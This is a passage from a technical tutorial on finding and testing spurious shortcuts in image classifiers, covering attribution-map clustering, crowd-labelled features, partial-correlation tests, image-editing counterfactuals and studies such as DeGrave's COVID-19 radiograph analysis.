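| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.5 | after the first | 1 |

The second eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the tag maps one coordinate and the horse maps another, so a standard clustering algorithm can separate them easily. In the last row, the pairs are too similar for the jump to indicate two groups.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher model's horse images, and two of them contained the tag. One had the tag in upright photographs and the other in wide ones, presumably because the tag's position and shape in the resized maps depend on the photograph's format. A group shows only where the maps are bright, so a person still has to work out what is in those places.

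For the deep network, large eigengaps in the aeroplane class led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padding. The network accepts only square images, so software had filled in the borders, mostly with plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, so the evidence that the network used the padding doesn't come only from the attribution maps.

Clustering can miss an artefact that appears in every image of a class. If every image carries the same watermark and the network always uses it, the maps form a single group and nothing stands out, although a reader would see the watermark in any one of them. Clustering is most useful for artefacts that appear in only some of a class's images, which someone reading single maps is likely to miss.

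### Software for the search

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source packages that together cover the whole procedure (XAI is short for explainable AI). Zennit computes the maps for networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and lets the user assign a different LRP rule to each type of layer. It can also temporarily rewrite parts of a network into a standard form, for example by merging a normalisation layer into its neighbour. This partly answers the objection that LRP maps depend on a network's internal structure. CoRelAy runs the preprocessing, graph and clustering steps and stores intermediate results, so the user can change one setting without starting again.

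ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. It plots each image as a point on a plane, with images that have similar maps close together. Selecting points shows the images with their maps overlaid. When Anders and colleagues repeated the PASCAL analysis, the bird class formed one fairly even cloud, while the horse class had several small outlying groups, each with a slightly different copyright notice on its images.

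They also tested the software on an artefact they had planted. For ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, they trained some networks on clean images and others on images where half of one class had a two-by-two-pixel grey box in the top-left corner. In testing, they put the box on the other class instead. The networks trained with the box consistently did worse, so they had learned to use it. Earlier work had proposed a score for how cleanly the SpRAy clusters separate as a weak sign of shortcut learning, but this score rose considerably for only some of the pairs. An automatic check based on it would have missed some networks that relied on the box.

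### How well clustering recovers a known cue

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder task, labelling each image by whether it contained a spurious cue. Several methods for correcting a biased network need such labels. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the "symmetric" versions, the cue matched the class on 98% of images, which left ten exceptions in each of two classes. In the "asymmetric" versions, only one class had exceptions. The table gives the percentage of correctly labelled images in each SpRAy group.

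| Task | Spurious cue | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark or bright square, symmetric | Background brightness | 100; 99.8 | 100; 81.8 |
| Smiling or not, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 99.1; 99.4 | 20.0; 58.3 |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital | 71.3; 64.5; 99.8 | 81.8 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 87.3; 96.5 | 76.1; 63.4 |
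| Blond or not, both versions | Gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

The 20% comes from a group of 30 images that SpRAy marked as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, though only six were. These labels are poor for correcting a network, but they are more useful to a person looking for an unknown artefact, because the share in the group was ten times the 2% of all unsmiling faces that had a bold watermark.

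The watermark result is still surprising because SpRAy became known for finding a tag. But every image in this dataset had a watermark and only its opacity varied, so the images did not divide cleanly into those with and without it. The few exceptions may also have differed too much from one another to form a recognisable pattern.

Gender is a more complex cue, combining hair, face shape, make-up and other features, and Delzer and Bender attribute the failure there mainly to this complexity. Another possible explanation is that the networks in the blond task depended less on their cue than most of the others did. Their worst-group accuracy was about 40%, against 2% for the symmetric squares task. SpRAy groups images by how the network handled them, whereas the scoring was based on whether the cue was present. If a network often ignores gender, there is no reason to expect its maps to divide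 by gender.

Some clusters followed features that nobody had chosen. A few tissue images, all in the healthy class, had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the blond task it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions because they needed labels for one particular cue. Both would probably be useful leads for someone who wasn't looking for a particular cue, though the experiments didn't establish whether the networks depended on either.

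A more serious problem is how much human guidance SpRAy needed. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand in ViRelAy. Of these settings, the choice of layer mattered most. SpRAy can cluster attributions from inside the network as well as pixel maps, which helps when two cues overlap in the image. Background brightness separated best at an intermediate layer, and the other cues usually near the output. Delzer and Bender could recognise a good setting because they knew the cue, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could reproduce their results. How readable the maps looked didn't reliably predict how well they would cluster.

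### Having people label a network's features

*Salient ImageNet* takes a different unit of inspection. Instead of sorting thousands of maps, people judge a few of the network's internal features for each class, and software carries their judgements over to other images. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, began with a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means that it had learned to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Earlier work had found that units in such networks often respond to things people can name. The layer before the output has 2,048 units, and Singla and Feizi ranked them for each class i by

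importance of unit j = (mean activation of j on images the network assigns to i) × (weight from j to i)

The importance score is again weight times value, but for internal units instead of pixels. An earlier method chose units by their connection with the network's errors, so it missed any spurious feature that leads to right answers. The importance score doesn't use errors, so it can detect a shortcut even when accuracy is high.

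For each of the top five units, five paid workers saw the five images that activated it most, with maps of where the activation lay. They also saw versions of these images that software had altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered versions help when a map covers two things. In one case, the map highlighted both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers then decided whether the feature that activated the unit was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious. Otherwise, they labelled it core.

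The analysis covered five features for each of 232 classes, including the classes that several networks classified most and least accurately. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks, so examining lower-ranked features would probably reveal more.

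To extend the labels, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that most activated each unit, and used the activation maps as masks. In a second survey, most workers agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the strongest and weakest of these images showed the same thing. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images. To test another network on it, one adds random noise z to an image x wherever the mask m is bright:

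x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

σ sets the strength of the noise, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Singla and Feizi added noise to the region instead of blacking it out because ImageNet networks were not trained on images with black patches.

The clearest case is the class "drake", where an ordinary ResNet-50 got 95.4% of the images right. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Across four ordinary networks, adding noise to all the spurious regions together lowered accuracy by about as much on average as adding noise to all the core regions.

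In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious feature caused a drop at least 20 points larger than some core feature did. This comparison is lenient, since a class needs only one strong spurious feature and one weak core feature to count. A core feature can also look weak because the network can use others instead. If a network recognises a drake equally well by its head or its wing, adding noise to the head alone will have little effect.

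Singla and Feizi's term "spurious" also covers more than artefacts. Like the water below the PASCAL boats, the water around a drake will appear in new photographs too, so a network that relies on it may lose little accuracy on a new source. Measuring any gap caused by this reliance would require images of drakes on land.

### Testing one suspected attribute

The workers' labels came from looking at maps, which is no help if people can't see the cue. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, though clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, dates from December 2025 and gets around this by having a second network look for the cue. It uses three networks:

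- the audited model, which predicts the class label and may have learned a shortcut
- a balanced model, which predicts the same label but trained on data where the suspected attribute is about equally common in each class
- an attribute predictor, which trained on the balanced data to predict the attribute itself

Each network produces a map for every test image, using Grad-CAM by default. A program divides each map into regions, such as grid squares, and ranks them by mean attribution. The median rank of each region across all images gives one overall ranking per network. If the audited model relies on the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute predictor's.

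Some resemblance is likely anyway, because all three networks may rank a face above the wall behind it. OSCAR therefore computes a partial correlation, which removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain. With r for an ordinary correlation and A, B and S for the audited model, the balanced model and the attribute predictor, it equals

ρ = (r(A,S) − r(A,B) × r(S,B)) / √((1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(S,B)²))

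If A and S each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, a correlation of 0.64 between A and S gives ρ = 0, because their shared resemblance to the balanced model accounts for all of that correlation. A correlation of 0.9 between them would give ρ = 0.72.

To test whether ρ could have arisen by chance, the program shuffles the region labels 10,000 times and counts how often a correlation at least as strong appears. The p-values are probably too small because the shuffling treats every region as independent, even though Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that neighbouring regions have nearly the same score.

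For the experiments, the researchers built strong correlations into the training data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the 10,000 training images for the audited model included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. In the ADNI brain scans, only two of the women had Alzheimer's disease. In CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs, the label was pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The partial correlations changed little when the program divided the images differently.

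| Dataset | Label | Attribute | ρ, ResNet50 | ρ, InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| CheXpert | Pleural effusion | Sex | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

High values of ρ under such extreme conditions would mean little if every network produced them. So the researchers trained further models on less skewed data, raising the share of exceptions in steps from 10% to 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose and ρ fell, to below zero on CelebA and towards zero on CheXpert. The networks still encoded almost as much information about gender. A simple classifier could predict gender from the CelebA ResNet50's last features with an AUC of 0.982 in the most skewed model and 0.972 in the balanced one. The partial correlation therefore tracked how much the networks used gender much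 more closely than whether they encoded it, a distinction Zech and colleagues had also found with their hospital-identifying network.

OSCAR also scores how much each region contributes to ρ. The main contributors were in the lower face on CelebA and spread over much of the image on CheXpert. To check these locations, the researchers used the scores to turn down the suspect regions inside the network and turn up the regions that the audited and balanced models shared. This raised the CelebA ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while moving the scores to random places gave an average of 21.1%. On CheXpert, the same treatment raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and slightly lowered it for InceptionV3. The results therefore support the shortcut's location well for CelebA but rather poorly for the radiographs.

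### Separating several shortcuts

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) keeps OSCAR's three networks but compares them on each image separately. Each image gets a shortcut map and a task map. The shortcut map marks where the audited model agrees with the attribute predictor beyond what the balanced model explains. The task map marks where the audited model agrees with the balanced model beyond what the attribute predictor explains. A program joins the two maps and sorts the images into groups, eight in most experiments. It uses either K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets an image belong to several groups in different degrees.

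This approach has been tried on CelebA, CheXpert, lymph-node tissue, skin lesions and Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In one CelebA group, nine of the ten most typical images showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. The network misclassified nine of the ten, although it classified 87% of the test set correctly. That group was one of two chosen for display because of their high error rates, so it is not a typical example.

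A test on separate images is more persuasive. Achara and colleagues formed the groups on half of the test images, measured each group's error rate, and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors across the datasets. An auditor can therefore use the groups to find images worth checking, even if the maps don't explain the errors correctly.

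It is less certain that the maps explain the network's unequal errors. Achara and colleagues covered the image regions in the brightest eighth of each map and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of class and attribute. For the CelebA ResNet50, covering the regions in the group's task map widened this gap by 42.2 points, and covering random regions widened it by 10.9. If the unequal errors came from the regions in the group's shortcut map, covering those regions should have narrowed the gap, but it widened the gap by 1.2 points. Covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap only on CheXpert and, for one of the two network types, on skin lesions.

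Covering regions makes an image look unusual, which could have hidden a benefit. When Achara and colleagues used the group maps to suppress shortcut regions and strengthen task regions inside the network, the gap did narrow on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 12.8 points. But part of that effect must come from the strengthening. Suppression alone didn't reliably help on the tissue and skin images, perhaps because differences between hospitals and cameras affect the colour and texture of the whole picture.

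A region scores highly on the shortcut maps when both networks rank it higher than the balanced model would predict, or when both rank it lower, so a bright cell may mark a place that both networks ignored. Achara and colleagues warn against treating these maps as proof of what caused a prediction.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Labels it needs | Extra models | Main blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
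| SpRAy | Class labels; a person to interpret the clusters | None | Artefacts on every image of a class; complex cues; very small groups |
| *Salient ImageNet* | Crowd labels for each feature; the masks follow from these | One adversarially trained network | Cues with no location; features outside the top five |
| OSCAR | The suspected attribute, for every image | A balanced model and an attribute predictor | Any other attribute; cues that move between images |
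| Shortcut groups | The suspected attribute, for every image | A balanced model and an attribute predictor | Any other attribute; poorly aligned images |

SpRAy and *Salient ImageNet* can reveal an artefact that nobody had thought of, so it makes sense to use them before OSCAR and its successor, which can only examine one that somebody has already named and labelled. Achara and colleagues similarly suggest first running a method that searches for groups of images with many errors, then testing attributes identified from those groups one at a time. OSCAR and its successor compare the same region across images, so they suit cropped faces and registered brain scans better than photographs of birds at various distances.

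Anyone who has labelled an attribute well enough to train a balanced model can also measure worst-group accuracy directly. In the OSCAR experiments, this simpler measure showed, without any maps, that the audited models did badly on the rare groups. The maps can add a location, which helps when the attribute is something like "hospital" and the developer needs to know whether to crop out a marker or correct the contrast.

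## Testing a suspected artefact by editing images

Searching through attribution maps can identify suspected artefacts, but even OSCAR's statistical test provides only correlational evidence, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* acknowledges. A more direct test is to change the suspected feature in an image, leave the rest alone and run the same trained network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they erased the horse tag. Almost any edit will change a network's output a little, so the tester needs to specify in advance what change would count as evidence that the network relies on the feature.

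### Stating a hypothesis that could fail

A testable hypothesis about an artefact specifies the feature, the classes it favours, the effect of removing, adding or swapping it, and the share of the accuracy gap it should explain. "The network seems to look at the corner" is hard to refute because it leaves out most of these details. For the horse photographs, a testable version might read: "The network uses copyright text as evidence for 'horse'. Erasing the text will lower the horse score more than erasing other patches of the same size, and pasting it onto photographs of cars will raise the horse score. The missing text accounts for at least half of the drop in accuracy on new photographs."

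Specifying the feature takes the most care. If the corner is bright, the network might be using the text, the pale rectangle on which it is printed or the grass around it, and each reading predicts different results:

| Edit | If the network uses the text | If it uses the pale rectangle | If it uses the grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the text with plain rectangle | Horse score falls | Little change | Little change |
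| Replace text and rectangle with grass | Horse score falls | Horse score falls | Little change, or a rise |
| Paste text and rectangle onto a car photograph | Horse score rises | Horse score rises | Little change |
| Paste grass into the corner of a car photograph | Little change | Little change | Horse score rises |

Removing a feature and adding it can give different results. Erasing the tag may barely lower the horse score if the network can recognise the horse without it, while pasting the tag onto a car shows whether the tag can raise the horse score without a horse. It also helps to run the test on images other than the ones that prompted the suspicion. Someone who tests twenty regions that have no effect and accepts any result with p below 0.05 should expect about one false positive.

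### DeGrave's study of COVID-19 radiographs

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) carried out every step, from measuring the performance gap to editing images and comparing the results with a control. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2021.

DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets. Dataset I was built like the training data of many classifiers from the pandemic. It combined 112,120 negative radiographs from the NIH with 408 radiographs, most of them positive, that others had collected from scientific publications and websites. Dataset II had 96,270 negative images from one hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same region. The researchers expected fewer artefacts in Dataset II because both classes came from one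 region and one research team had published both.

For each dataset, they trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on five random splits and tested it on held-out images from both datasets.

| Training data | Same-source AUC | New-source AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The dataset that looked cleaner produced the larger loss.

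Before blaming artefacts, the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler models had gaps at least as large, as did a network with one output for COVID-19 instead of fifteen for different conditions. The labels could also have explained the gap, because radiographs chosen for publication probably show clearer disease than radiographs of everyone with a positive laboratory test. The researchers relabelled Dataset II so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The same-source AUC was then 0.973 and the new-source AUC 0.74, so most of the gap remained.

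The attribution maps came from expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images, here COVID-negative radiographs from the training data, so that no single arbitrary baseline can hide an artefact. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and laterality markers (left-or-right tokens like those in Zech's maps), which differed in style between the positive and negative sources. In many positive images the maps highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be at the upper border, slightly higher than in the negative images.

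DeGrave and colleagues looked for further suspects with counterfactual images, altered versions of real images that show what would have to differ for an image to belong to the other class. They used a CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. One generator, G, turns negative radiographs into images that resemble positive ones, and the other, F, does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. A third part of the training objective penalises

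average of ‖F(G(X)) − X‖ + average of ‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖

where X is a negative image and Y a positive one. An image that goes to the other class and back should return unchanged, which discourages the generators from redrawing the patient. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added and removed markers and altered the image borders.

The classifiers assigned most of the generated images to the new class. Their AUC against the original labels fell to 0.14 on one dataset and 0.11 on the other. So the generators had changed features that the classifiers used, but they had changed lungs, markers and borders together. The generators had also learned only from the radiographs, not from the classifiers, so a marker in a generated image shows only that the classes differ in their markers.

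Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative radiograph. In a second negative radiograph, they moved the shoulder region to the top corners, then repeated this with another image. They recorded the change in the log odds of COVID-19, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Log odds of zero mean even odds.

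As a control, they made 1,000 random edits for each test, using patches of the same size as the marker or the shoulder region. They then computed

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

Here p is the significance level, n is the number of random edits, and r is the number of random edits that moved the output further in the predicted direction than the real edit did. If the marker were no more important than any other patch, the real edit would be equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 edits, so its chance of ranking at least as high as it did would be (r + 1)/(n + 1). Adding 1 to both r and n counts the real edit and prevents a p-value of zero, which 1,000 random edits could not justify. The values of r in the table are calculated from the reported p-values.

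| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | r | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 | 0.005 |
| The same edit on another image | −8.75 | −3.33 | 6 | 0.007 |

The control accounts for the size of the patch and the damage done by cutting and pasting, but not for contrast. A bright letter might affect a network more than a patch of grey tissue does, even if the letter had nothing to do with the class. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped markers that the maps had *not* highlighted, in another pair of radiographs, and the log odds moved by less than 0.1 (p = 0.251 and 0.900). Text alone was therefore not enough to move the output, and in these few images the maps had highlighted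 the markers that affected it.

The edits establish that the networks responded to the markers and to the position of the shoulders, but they are weaker evidence about the performance gap. None of the four edits in the table would have changed the diagnosis at a 50% threshold. The negative image's predicted probability rose from about one in a million to 49.8%, and the positive image's fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. A shift in the score can still lower the AUC by changing how images rank against each other, but measuring that would require edits across a whole test set. A p-value of 0.001 from one radiograph means that the marker stood out from other patches in that radiograph, but it can't show how many other radiographs would give the same result.

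DeGrave and colleagues also argue that a test on a new source can miss shortcuts because some cues carry over, such as a difference in the shoulders that was similar in both datasets. They therefore conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They support this partly by showing that networks can learn to predict a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-rays, with an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. But the link between direction and disease was reversed between the datasets. In Dataset I, images taken from front to back made up 40% of the NIH collection and 26% of the mostly positive collection, while in Dataset II they made up 5% of the negatives and 58% of the positives. A network that relied on direction would have done worse on the other dataset, so this cue can't have raised the new-source scores.

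### How much of the gap one artefact explains

To estimate how much of the gap an artefact explains, a tester needs accuracies over many edited images. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of same-source test images right and 78% of new-source images. The gap to explain is 17 points, whatever the training accuracy. The maps highlight a tag, so the tester erases it from the same-source images and, separately, erases random patches of equal size.

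| Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Same-source, unedited | 95% |
| Same-source, random patches erased | 94% |
| Same-source, tag erased | 84% |
| New-source, unedited | 78% |

Erasing the tag lowers performance by 11 points, but erasing any other area of the same size lowers it by 1. So about 10 of the 17 points, or 59%, are tied to the tag. The other 7 might come from other artefacts, blurrier pictures or a different mix of patients.

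This reading assumes that erasing the tag imitates what happens at the new source. In the earlier example with f = o + 3t, the tag causes the whole 50-point gap, but erasing it leaves every answer right, so by this test the tag would account for none of the gap. Half of the new-source images in that example carry the wrong tag, and only a swap imitates that. Erasure therefore suits a watermark that other collections lack, but hospital markers that another hospital prints differently call for a swap.

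The subtraction is also valid only if erasing random patches does the same incidental damage as erasing the tag. If the tag is always in a corner and the random patches sometimes cover the object, the control lowers accuracy too much and the estimate of the tag's effect comes out too low. Erasing patches in the other three corners would be a fairer comparison.

Another assumption is that the effects add up, so that losing the tag causes the same 10-point drop whether or not the images also differ in other ways. Photographs from the new source may also be darker. A classifier that could recognise a well-lit object without its tag might fail on a poorly lit one, and the missing tag would then account for more than 10 points.

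The numbers also have sampling error. With 400 images in each condition, treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. The interpretation also depends on how common the tag is. If only a fifth of the images carry it, a 10-point loss means that roughly half of the tagged images went from right to wrong.

Pasting each class's usual tag onto the new-source images would further test the estimate. If the missing tag explains most of the gap, accuracy should rise well above 78%. If it stays at 78%, the 84% result probably had another cause, such as the way the software filled the hole.

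### Edits that change more than the artefact

Moving a patient's shoulders into the corners of an image looks unnatural, as grey or black patches do, because it produces an anatomy that no patient has. Generative models can make more natural edits, and researchers have tested several for this purpose since 2025, but it is then hard to know what else the generator changed.

A generator can produce a counterfactual, a version of the image with the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction. In one image from Delzer and Bender's smile classifier, the generator turned an unsmiling face into a "smiling" one by making the watermark more opaque, without changing the mouth as a sound counterfactual would. Like an attribution map, such an edit suggests a hypothesis about which part of the image affects the prediction, but it also shows the direction of the effect. The method has to exclude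 tiny pixel changes that flip the prediction without altering anything a person could name, and ideally each counterfactual should change only one concept.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods of this kind as fragile. Diffusion models build an image by gradually removing noise, so the classifier that guides them has to work on noisy intermediate images. Oueslati and colleagues instead build the classifier into the generator, which lets a user switch named concepts on or off. But the concepts then steer the generator's own classifier, so anyone auditing a different classifier would still have to run the finished images through that classifier.

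To test whether a classifier relies on a suspected artefact, one can change that feature in the image and see whether the prediction changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCF, a generator that can make such edits to chest radiographs. RadCF takes a radiograph and its recorded attributes (view, sex, age and whether there is fluid around the lungs) and works backwards to the random noise that would have produced the image. The user then changes one attribute, such as the view, and RadCF generates the image again from the same noise, which should preserve the patient's anatomy.

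To test whether such edits expose a shortcut, Xing and colleagues trained one classifier at each of ten simulated strengths of association between the view and fluid around the lungs. Editing images to switch the view changed 11% of the predictions when there was no association and 47% when it was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was little help in detecting the shortcut.

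If an edit changed only the view, a classifier that ignored the view would give the same prediction. The 11% therefore means that either the weakly biased classifiers were already somewhat sensitive to view or the edits altered something else. There is evidence that the edits did alter something else, because a separate classifier found the requested view in 99.6% of the flipped images but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of that shortfall is the separate classifier's own error, but it found the original fluid status more often after edits to sex (80.7%) or age (82.7%), so flipping the view probably changed how much fluid some images appeared to show. The rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence than the 47% alone, because imperfect edits affect the weakly biased classifiers too.

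The generator may also have learned spurious associations from its training data. RadCF's method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the image, but Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate this assumption. For example, if sicker patients are more likely both to be imaged front-to-back and to have a breathing tube, a generator trained without labels for tubes could add one when it changes the view to front-to-back.

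*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a visible form of this problem in a program that adds a disease to a healthy radiograph according to a text prompt. Two radiology readers, one of them a resident, judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, though they saw no real images for comparison. The program usually added the requested disease, but an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most prompts for other diseases, and in 92% of the images for fluid in the lungs.

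Cooke and colleagues used the edits on four existing chest radiograph models. Adding one disease raised the predictions for all the other diseases tested, which they take as likely evidence of shortcuts. A higher prediction for an enlarged heart may have been correct, so they compared the predictions with the readers' findings. A rise in the hernia prediction after an edit for lung fluid is harder to justify. But each comparison was between an untouched original and a generated image, so any effect of the generator itself was included in the measured change. Cooke and colleagues warn that the edits may also have made changes too subtle for human readers to see. Redrawing the healthy radiograph without adding a disease would provide a control equivalent to a random patch.

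*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that automates the whole procedure. The agent proposes attributes that might influence a classifier, designs experiments to test them and revises its list. It then scores its conclusion by comparing the classifier's responses to new images with and without the attribute, which guards against a hypothesis that fits only the images it was based on.

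### Artefacts that overlap the object or replace one another

A chest drain is harder to test than a tag in an empty corner because it crosses the lung that contains the disease. A patch large enough to hide the drain may hide the disease too, and if the score then falls, either could have caused it. Adding the artefact often works better, since a healthy chest has no disease for an added drain to hide. A generative model can be used to remove the drain and redraw the lung beneath, but this is hard. When Xing and colleagues adapted RadCF to add and remove medical devices, a separate classifier found the requested result in only 72.9% of cases.

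A network can also use one artefact when another is missing. For example, erasing a tag might lower accuracy by 1 point, no more than erasing a random patch does, and erasing a dark border might also lower it by 1 point. Both look harmless when tested separately, but if erasing both lowers accuracy by 12 points, the network was using whichever one remained. A network can instead respond only when both artefacts are present. Erasing either one then removes the whole effect, so adding the two losses together counts it twice. Editing suspected artefacts together as well as separately can reveal both cases, although ten suspects have 1,024 combinations.

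This is a serious problem for radiographs, where Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. *PRISM* (2025) reports that a classifier continued to detect medical devices in radiographs after a generator had removed them, probably because it had learned to infer devices from the fluid around the lungs that often accompanied them in the data. Someone who tested only the effect of removing the devices might have concluded that the classifier didn't depend on their appearance, when it may have been using both cues.

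Other features of the images could also have given the networks the same information as the text that Dhont and colleagues suspected. After the researchers retrained the four networks on images of the lungs alone, two found about the same share of the COVID-19 cases in the Spanish images as before. The other two found more (64% instead of 48%, and 71% instead of 55%), so features outside the lungs may have affected some networks' predictions.

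### What a network encodes and what it uses

Some suspected features have no single region to erase. A patient's age, for example, affects the bones, heart and lungs, as well as the risk of disease. A common alternative to editing the image is a probe, a small model that predicts the attribute from the numbers in one of the network's last layers, like the one that recovered gender from the CelebA networks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework that combines several kinds of shortcut test, notes that probes can often recover such attributes.

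As the CelebA networks showed, a network can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose an inner layer computes both the object o and the tag t, but the final layer gives t a weight of zero, so that f = o. A probe could read the tag perfectly from the inner layer, but editing the tag would never change the output.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in NIH radiographs. A probe could predict age from these networks with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained specifically to predict age. The networks had therefore encoded some information about age, although they weren't trained to do so.

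To find out whether encoding age affected the network's diagnoses, Brown and colleagues gave it a second output that predicted age. During training, they could strengthen the signal from this output, which made the shared layers encode age more, or reverse it, which made them encode age less. They trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 settings, and measured how much each network's performance varied across ages.

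Separation, s, is the average size of the slopes of two logistic curves. One curve describes how the chance of detecting the condition changes with age among patients who have it, and the other describes how the chance of a false alarm changes with age among patients who don't. Over Δ years, performance changes by a factor of roughly e^(sΔ), so s = 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode age better, and so predict it with less error, should have higher separation. A shortcut would therefore appear as a negative correlation between the age error and separation.

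| Training data for lung fluid | Correlation | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (patients with fluid 3 years older on average) | −0.224 | 0.0156 |
| Biased (11 years older) | −0.668 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Balanced (ages about equal) | 0.116 | 0.218 |

Networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years encoded age equally well, so a probe would have given them the same score. But performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those with balanced training and by 47% in those with biased training.

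Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-condition classifier. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied a lot with age. Although these findings suggested a shortcut, the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.0746), and they concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the variation. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have included too few of them. The result doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original radiographs.

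The test detects an association but doesn't measure how much harm the association does. Its results can be misleading if the training settings don't change the encoding enough or if some age groups are small. It also evaluates a way of training, because all 125 networks are newly trained, whereas editing an image tests the network that a hospital intends to use.

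## Testing the diagnosis by changing the training data or the model

Changing what the network learns is a stronger test than editing the images shown to a trained network. If reliance on an artefact causes the accuracy gap, a network trained without the artefact, or with its influence removed, should do better on new-source images. In the earlier example with f = o + 3t, randomly assigning tags to the training images would make the tag useless for predicting the label. The network should then give the tag no weight, and new-source accuracy should rise from 50% to 100%.

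The simplest test is to delete every training image that carries the artefact and train again. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this also removes useful features, which hurts most when data are scarce. Deleting the tagged fifth of the horse photographs, for example, would leave fewer horses to learn from, and that alone could lower accuracy. A fair comparison would therefore delete the same number of untagged horse photographs from a second copy of the training set.

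### Balancing the training images

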